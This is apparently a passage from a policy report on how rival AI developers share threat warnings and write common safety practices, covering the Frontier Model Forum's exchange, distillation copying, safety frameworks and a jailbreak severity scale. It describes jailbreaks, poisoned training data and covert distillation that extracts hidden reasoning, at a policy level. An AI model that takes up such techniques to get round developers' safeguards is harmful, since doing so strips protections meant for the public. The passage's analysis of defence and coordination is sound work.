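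The last row probably explains most of the difference. The chemical companies would have had to test their substitutes anyway, and the coming limits on CFCs gave them a deadline, so the joint programme saved them money and time. It did not persuade them to care more about toxicity, and no company had to give up a profitable product for the others. AI developers have fewer tests that they must all pass before a sale, so they save less by sharing the cost. If governments or large customers demanded the same safety evidence from every developer, a joint programme on the chemical industry's scale would become much more attractive, even to companies that did not trust each other.

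## Confidential exchange of threats and vulnerabilities

AI developers have more sensitive information to share than the chemical companies, which had little to hide from each other beyond their lists of impurities. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of one company's model, the same method may work on other companies' models, so rivals need to hear about it before criminals do. But a company that warns its rivals also admits a weakness to them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange such warnings in confidence. They appear to have used it, but they have published so little about the results that outsiders can't tell whether it has made their models much safer.

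### Why companies withhold warnings

A company may keep a safety problem quiet because it is embarrassing. Its lawyers may also worry that a written warning will become evidence in court that the company knew about the danger. If the warning concerns an unreleased model, rivals learn how far the company has got. Some information is also dangerous in itself. For example, anyone who gets hold of a jailbreak, a technique for making a model do what its safeguards should prevent, can use it.

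An intermediary can reduce each of these worries, though it can't remove any of them.

| Worry | What an intermediary can add | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | A contract that keeps warnings confidential | Rivals still learn about the flaw |
| Liability | Legal review of what members may share | A court may still demand the documents |
| Lost advantage | Agreed categories, and limits on how recipients use a warning | Recipients can't forget what they learned about a rival's progress |
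| Misuse | A secure channel with few recipients | Every extra recipient is another possible leak |

Sharing also costs money, and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that preparing a report and having it checked costs a company $20,000, and that each of the five other members saves $10,000 by reading it. The report is worth $50,000 to them and nothing to the company that wrote it. If all six companies share ten reports a year, each spends $200,000 and receives 50 reports worth $500,000, for a net gain of $300,000. A company that reads the others' reports but writes none gains $500,000.

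With these invented numbers, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and confidentiality does not resolve it. They could resolve it by excluding any company that never contributes, which would then lose $500,000 a year to save $200,000. This works only if members can see who contributes.

### What the members agreed

The Forum announced the agreement on March 28, 2025, after its staff had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

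- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or normal working. Examples are jailbreaks and poisoned data, meaning harmful examples that an attacker slips into a model's training material.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A warning might cover who is behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

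Every member signed the agreement, but sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no minimum contribution and no penalty for companies that don't share. Recipients may use a warning only for nine listed purposes related to safety or security, such as improving their defences, testing their own models or creating training data that closes a known safety gap. A rival would find it hard to prove that a company had used a warning for anything else.

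The third category could matter most for a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, slow development becomes harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its progress. A developer that told its rivals about a dangerous new ability before releasing the model would shorten the time its progress stayed hidden. It would also reveal that it was ahead, which might make its rivals speed up. This is probably the hardest kind of information to share, and no example of such sharing has become public.

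Before there was a contract, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. Since this material was going to be public, rivals would have learned most of it anyway. The contract was meant to let companies share information they would never publish.

### The first year's results

On February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also drawn on the exchange to produce sets of test questions and guidance for members on how models should answer biology and computer security questions that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. Members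 separately contributed to a common scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is, presented in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

In May the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) described the first year as promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example. The Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or how often a recipient changed something as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute regularly or two of them send nearly all the warnings. The Forum's page on the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three public updates, the latest of which is the May brief.

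There are good reasons to keep individual warnings secret, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, the number of members that sent at least one, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the share that led to a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker or identify a company. They wouldn't show what members would have told each other without the Forum, because security staff at rival companies often know each other and can call directly. But a jailbreak that one company found and five others fixed within days would be fairly convincing evidence that the Forum made a difference, especially if the companies confirmed that they had heard about it only through the Forum.

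The Forum also said in February that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and it has not announced that any outside company has joined. A wider exchange would catch more problems, since attackers can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. But each new participant would make the others less certain that a warning will stay secret, so members may become less frank as the group grows.

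### Sharing a warning is different from reporting an accident

Much of the May brief distinguishes between three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which everyone both gives and receives information. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

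The Forum's main argument for separating the first two is that companies will share less if sharing can get them into trouble. Suppose an engineer notices that a model came close to giving dangerous instructions. Rivals could learn from this near miss, but if describing it to them automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, the company's lawyers might tell the engineer to say nothing. The Forum therefore thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better, and wants reporting laws to define serious incidents precisely.

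The argument is sound but limited, and it also benefits the companies that fund the Forum, because narrow definitions mean fewer reports to the authorities. A confidential exchange among companies does not help the public if they all decide to leave a flaw unfixed. Mandatory reporting can expose this, at least after something has gone wrong. The Forum treats confidential exchange and mandatory reporting as complementary, and warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond.

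### What the Forum can afford

The exchange runs on a small budget. The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, not counting the separate $12 million research fund. Split equally among six members, the 2025 revenue comes to $500,000 each.

The Forum spent 55% of its total on programmes in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest on administration. At those rates, it had between $1.65 million and $1.83 million for programmes in 2025 if it spent all its revenue. That would pay for five or six specialists, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, including overheads. They would have to cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of the models and safety frameworks as well as the exchange of warnings.

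This budget is enough to maintain a secure channel, pay for legal advice and organise meetings, but not to employ a team that watches for attacks around the clock or inspectors who check whether members are holding something back. The members' own security teams presumably do most of the technical work, and their time doesn't appear in the Forum's accounts, so the small budget doesn't prove that members share little information. But because the Forum can't pay for inspectors, it depends on what members choose to tell it.

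### Warnings about copied models

The best-documented use of the exchange concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation when outsiders do it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms. For example, they may send a model huge numbers of difficult questions and try to extract its written reasoning, which companies normally hide from users.

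In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about such attempts, especially by Chinese competitors, according to people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the companies wanted to detect copying, identify those responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

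The companies have a safety argument for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) argues that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. A copy that writes good code might help an attacker whom the original would have refused. Meserole told Congress in June that criminals of all kinds can use such a copy once its makers release it openly.

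The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. Chinese developers release most of their models for anyone to download, which makes them cheaper to use than American ones. The American companies had not yet published evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

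In the earlier example, a company paid $20,000 to write a report and got nothing back. Warnings about copying, however, can benefit the sender. If OpenAI passes on details of a suspicious group of accounts, Anthropic may find the same group in its own records and send back further clues. OpenAI also benefits when Anthropic blocks the copier, because a cheap copy of Claude would compete with ChatGPT too. If those benefits were worth $30,000 to the sender, it would gain $10,000 by sharing the report even if nobody ever returned the favour. By contrast, a company that reports a jailbreak mainly helps its direct competitors improve their products.

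The copying case shows that fierce rivals can share sensitive information through the exchange, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so when the only gain is safety. However, the Forum reported exchanges of jailbreaks two months before the news about copying, which suggests that members don't use the channel only to protect revenue. Copying may also make up less of what they share than the public record suggests. OpenAI had a strong reason to publicise its efforts because it was complaining to Congress about the Chinese developer DeepSeek at the time, while a company gains little from announcing that a rival privately told it about a flaw.

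Even with so much money at stake, the companies shared little because they were unsure what competition law allowed, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. They may have had more reason to worry here than with jailbreaks, since companies that coordinate to shut out a competitor look more like a cartel than companies that fix a security flaw together. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on competition law, export controls, and whether information that companies volunteer to the government could become public. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring such collaboration.

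In a memo on April 23, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups, mainly Chinese, of using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to copy American models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* that the administration planned to tell companies what it knew about these campaigns and to improve coordination between the companies.

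It is unclear whether the exchange has reduced copying, because there is no count of attempts from before April. By September, American developers were warning the authorities about more sophisticated attempts (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*), but copying might have been worse without the exchange. Direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but copiers can also buy records of conversations from third parties.

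### What older exchanges achieved

Companies in other industries have shared warnings about cyberattacks for decades. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where members report attacks and receive alerts based on each other's reports. The banks' centre opened the following year. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, partly to deal with copying. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, arguing that this is quicker than creating new ones.

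These centres have lasted, which suggests that their members find them useful, but there is little measured evidence that they prevent attacks. Members may suffer fewer break-ins because of the alerts, or because companies that join already take security seriously. The amount of information shared is easier to measure, and the results aren't always encouraging. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the number of technical signs of attacks shared through an automated government system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. An exchange with six members could be just as vulnerable to losing one major contributor.

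Legal protection helps companies share information but doesn't give them a reason to. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted Congress to renew a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks. According to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025), he thought companies would have a stronger incentive to share if they saw the government act on what they had told it. The same probably applies to the Forum. A security team is more likely to send another warning if it hears that its last one stopped an attack at another company.

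Airlines have the most impressive record. In the late 1990s, airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the death rate in American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. The team studied past accidents, identified the causes that killed the most people and chose the measures it expected to help most. Members adopted these measures voluntarily, and the team tracked the results. According to the FAA, the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

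The team doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator also mentions new aircraft and new rules. The government also made one of the team's first measures compulsory, equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Still, the team could not simply declare success, because its target was public and it did not control the count of deaths. The Forum has set no comparable target.

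Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data and confidential reports from their staff. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, and the rules forbid using it to punish contributors. This makes it possible to study dangerous situations that didn't end in a crash. But the data can help prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found existing records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come fairly close to each other near that airport.

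Airlines have some advantages that AI developers lack. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and telling a rival about a faulty procedure does not help it build a better plane. The regulator also belongs to the team and can turn its advice into law, whereas no regulator sits on the Forum's board. AI developers could still copy the method. They could agree on a few outcomes to reduce, such as the number of days a known jailbreak keeps working on members' models, and have an outsider measure them.

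The US government has built its own exchange for flaws that AI finds in other people's software. President Trump ordered it in June 2026. In July, the White House announced that the exchange would bring AI developers together with companies that run essential services to share what they found and avoid duplicating work, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. It is named Gold Eagle, and it checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to those who can fix them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes participation as voluntary and notes that companies still face questions about liability and confidentiality. One advantage of Gold Eagle over the Forum is that it includes the people who have to repair the software.

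### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Forum, announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries, which their researchers had made in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, raised the question of whom to tell first. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

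Both companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw privately tells those who can deal with it and delays publication to give them time to act. Normally the finder tells the company that makes the faulty software. In this case the flaw was in the mathematics, so organisations everywhere needed to switch to other methods. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish how they had reached them.

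On December 2, three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries and assessed the danger together with officials, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The next day, eight technology companies publicly backed the government's call for a faster switch.

No forum appears to have played a part. The joint statement mentions only the government, and the agencies dealt directly with the companies. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) lists all eight companies. They include Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, which don't belong to the Forum, but not Meta, which does, so the Forum seems unlikely to have been the organiser. The two companies could have warned other members privately, since an AI model that can find such weaknesses fits the agreement's third category well, but nobody has said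 that they did.

The two companies cooperated even though it meant giving up the credit that publishing a major discovery brings. They also issued a joint statement, which is rare for them, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, they announced no suspension and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

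Other developers may still need to know more. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A rival whose next model could find the same weaknesses will have trouble blocking that specific kind of help if it doesn't know which methods are affected, but telling it would spread dangerous knowledge to another company. The Forum's confidential channel is meant for such decisions, at least among its six members.

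## Writing common safety practices

A written safety practice can reach every developer, including those that would never join a forum, while a confidential warning helps only the companies that receive it. A written practice also gives outsiders a standard to hold companies to. Companies usually develop a common practice in five steps: they agree on terms, someone writes a draft, the companies negotiate over it, an organization publishes the result, and companies adopt it. AI developers have moved through these steps fastest when the text left the hard decisions to each company. For example, twelve developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, but each decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before its strictest rules apply.

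### How commercial stakes slow agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body, writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. A working group forms to address a problem, anyone may post a draft, and the group revises it until the chair judges that there is "rough consensus", meaning that well over half the active participants support it. A steering group then asks the whole organisation for comments before it publishes the standard.

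This process slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked the slowdown to the arrival of business on the internet. He measured commercial stakes by the share of commercial addresses on each working group's mailing list. A group can also be slow because its problem is hard or its chair is busy, so he compared standards with documents that the same groups published only for information, which went through the same process but gave companies little reason to fight over them.

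In the 2010 manuscript of the paper, Simcoe estimated that each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, so a typical standard took about eight months longer. Other versions of the comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly five months to a year in total.

A simple example shows why companies hold out. Suppose another month of argument costs each company $1 million, and a company that keeps objecting has a one in four chance of getting its own design adopted instead of a rival's. If adoption is worth $2 million, objecting gains the company $500,000 on average, which is less than the month costs, so it gives in. If the market grows and adoption becomes worth $10 million, the average gain rises to $2.5 million and the company keeps objecting.

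The winner could end the argument by compensating the losers, such as by licensing its patents cheaply. In Simcoe's model, delay becomes excessive only if companies care who wins and such concessions are costly. Standards by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, and Simcoe suspects this is because they were less able or willing to make concessions. A multi-stakeholder forum could face similar delays, since many of its members have no products or patents to bargain with.

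### Why agent standards hold without inspectors

Competing AI developers adopted one common standard, the Model Context Protocol, months before they had a forum for it. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 as a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. (AI agents are models that carry out tasks by operating other software.) The foundation sits under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software, and had the backing of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

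The table shows why. Companies A and B can each build their agents on standard X or standard Y. A prefers X and B prefers Y, but both do badly if their products can't work together. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The companies may argue for a long time about which standard to choose. But once they have settled on X, nobody has to check that B complies, because leaving X would lower B's payoff from 3 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two companies that have agreed to be careful can each gain by breaking the agreement.

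A safety rule that costs money to follow causes most of its difficulty after companies agree to it, whereas connection standards cause most of theirs before. Companies may accept such a safety rule quickly because they don't expect anyone to enforce it or because its wording is loose, so a fast agreement on safety doesn't necessarily mean they are close to real cooperation.

### How safety frameworks spread

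METR first proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published the third on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more companies had signed by February 7, 2025: Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

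| Period | Companies that published a first framework | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 12 |

The total matches those in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), which reported that the number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled during 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) still counted twelve.

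All twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments, but eight other signatories have kept their promises only in part or not at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

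### What made companies publish

Imitation explains some of the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That claim is plausible for OpenAI, which published its framework three months later. Google DeepMind took eight months and published just before the Seoul summit, which probably mattered at least as much. Governments had also already been asking for such documents. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

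The summit best explains the number of frameworks. Signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all did so in the first ten days of that month. Four companies on two continents are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document at the same time for unrelated reasons.

There is less evidence that the Frontier Model Forum made companies publish frameworks. All six of its members have one, compared with six of the 14 signatories outside it. But the signatories without one include three Chinese developers and several companies whose models were well behind the leaders', which could explain the gap. The Forum's first brief on frameworks came too late for the earliest ones, but it appeared three months before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs, so it could have helped them with the content. The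 Forum's list of publications dates its second brief, on thresholds, to February 7, 2025, after Meta had published its framework and only days before Amazon and Microsoft published theirs.

No law required the early frameworks, although companies may have hoped they would head off stricter rules. The law matters more now, because California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its regular *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

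Companies have also influenced legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that modest American state bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the strictest bills failed. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. A practice that a few companies write for themselves can therefore bind competitors who never agreed to it, but the companies that write it also gain influence over how demanding the law will be.

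### The same headings, different thresholds

METR's comparison shows how much the twelve frameworks have in common.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan to update the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 |
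| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that every company accepts restrict companies least. Fewer companies accept elements that could stop a product or force them to discover that a model is dangerous. METR's table describes the frameworks as of December 2025, and two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

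Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap is largest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where combining the best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. The scores measure what companies have written down, not how well they follow it. Still, they suggest that a forum could usefully help each company adopt practices that a rival has already shown to be workable.

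Companies may mean different things even when they use the same words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can complete an attack without human help. The members' own thresholds differ more than this description suggests.

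| Company | What crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled attacker in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | For example, breaking into a well-protected company network with no human help |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

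Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm follows. The Forum's report also lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the policy it comes from stated that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Eleven days after the Forum published its report, Anthropic released a new version of its policy that left out cyber operations. Setting a threshold is mostly a matter of deciding what counts as "significant" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have yet to agree on this.

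Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. If a model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm would rise to $225 million, so the model would add $125 million. The researchers then adjust for how a company releases the model, since people who can download it may be able to remove its safeguards. An auditor could apply the same calculation to every company, and a company that wanted a stricter threshold could keep one.

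The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one thirtieth of the main estimate. Two honest companies could therefore start from very different figures. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to propose any number. They had more success with models that automate AI research, where they would look for a break in the trend of AI progress. That test covers what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written about this risk.

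Without a common minimum, companies can copy weak rules as easily as strong ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level and will add some of the stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

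The starting point matters in an assurance game. If two companies both follow the old rule, they start with strong safeguards and neither has a reason to drop them. If both follow the new rule, they start at the lower level and each waits for the other to strengthen its safeguards. A forum could help by setting a common date for adopting the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did keep its existing protections, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the costs were comparable. That promise would help good practices spread, but only after a competitor had adopted them.

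### A common scale for jailbreaks

Companies will probably find it easier to agree on how to measure a problem than on when to stop selling a product. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, the Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or work on a minor one before a dangerous one.

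The idea started with Anthropic. In June 2026, the US government blocked people who were not US citizens from using two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available worldwide again, it published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on the draft on July 3. Anthropic had begun work on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

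The Forum's version combines scores in four categories, which correspond closely to those in Anthropic's draft. The explanations here follow the draft.

| Forum's category | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available |
| Capability scope | How many different harmful tasks it works for |
| Ease of deployment | How little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it |
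| Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker could find or obtain it |

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic used the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner detects it now, so finding it would add nothing to what attackers can already do, and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

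Officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework in the Frontier Model Forum's announcement. Meta, the sixth member, did not contribute a statement, though that doesn't mean it objects. Three of the five had already been working on Anthropic's draft, so the Forum's clearest contribution was adding OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named as a partner. OpenAI might well have been slower to accept a scale that carried its main rival's name.

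The framework has been published but not yet adopted. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the scores will mean little. None of the five companies promised in the announcement to fix a jailbreak of a given severity within a set time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of what outside researchers report and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale could help with disputes over severity, but it wouldn't change who decides when to update safeguards.

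A rating scale is like a connection standard in that it is easy to adopt and becomes more useful as more companies use it, so it is a good subject for an industry body. Companies would have more to lose from a rule requiring them to take a model offline if it scored above a certain level, and would probably take much longer to agree on one.

### Guidance from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI involves media organisations and civil society groups in writing its guidance. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which it released in February 2023, covers images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. The guidance applies to the companies that build the tools, the people who create content and the platforms that distribute it. It recommends that they get consent from the people they depict and tell audiences what is synthetic, using either visible labels or hidden signals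 such as watermarks.

Ten organisations supported the guidance at its launch, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Supporters agree to contribute case studies of how they apply the guidance, so there is more evidence of adoption than for most voluntary guidance, although they choose which cases to describe. In February 2024 Meta announced that the hidden markers in its AI-generated images were in line with the Partnership's best practices. But Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably have started to label AI-generated content without the Partnership, because they had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop ways to mark it, and they faced a year of major elections. The Partnership may have made their methods more alike.

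In October 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. A developer selects the type of model and the type of release, from a closed research version to a free download, and receives a list of matching practices. More capable models and more open releases call for more precautions. This guidance seems to have no similar set of case studies, and much of its advice, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, is also in the Seoul commitments, so it is very hard to tell whether any developer follows such advice because of the Partnership.

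### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Western companies had made similar promises in Seoul, and Zhipu signed both documents. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei did not sign in Seoul, so the Chinese alliance reached important developers that the British and South Korean governments had not.

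According to METR, none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments has published a framework. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cites binding Chinese requirements for labelling content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary national standards for managing risk. The institute judges that these give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. A Chinese company that already answers to its government may see little benefit in publishing a document for foreign readers. But without a published framework, foreign rivals have more difficulty judging how careful the company is, and may assume it is careless.

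### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that could pose large-scale risks. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. They worked through several drafts with comments from about 1,000 participants, among them developers, academics and civil society groups.

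Work on the European text began in the autumn of 2024, and the final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. CSIS thinks the Seoul commitments probably came out of negotiations with companies in the weeks before the summit. One would expect this difference in speed from Simcoe's findings, since the European text had legal consequences and was therefore worth fighting over.

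The European code is also more exact than the Seoul commitments, which let each signatory set its own thresholds in whatever terms it chooses. Signatories of the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and supply their frameworks to the AI Office. The code covers some harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that American state laws leave out.

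By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to every company that offers such a model in Europe. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets the same duties. The Seoul commitments had no such legal backing. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul and is still on METR's list of companies that haven't published one. As a signatory of the code, however, it must give one to the AI Office if its models fall under the stricter duties. Meta refused to sign, but it was among the five companies that published or updated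 fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

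## Whether members keep what they agreed

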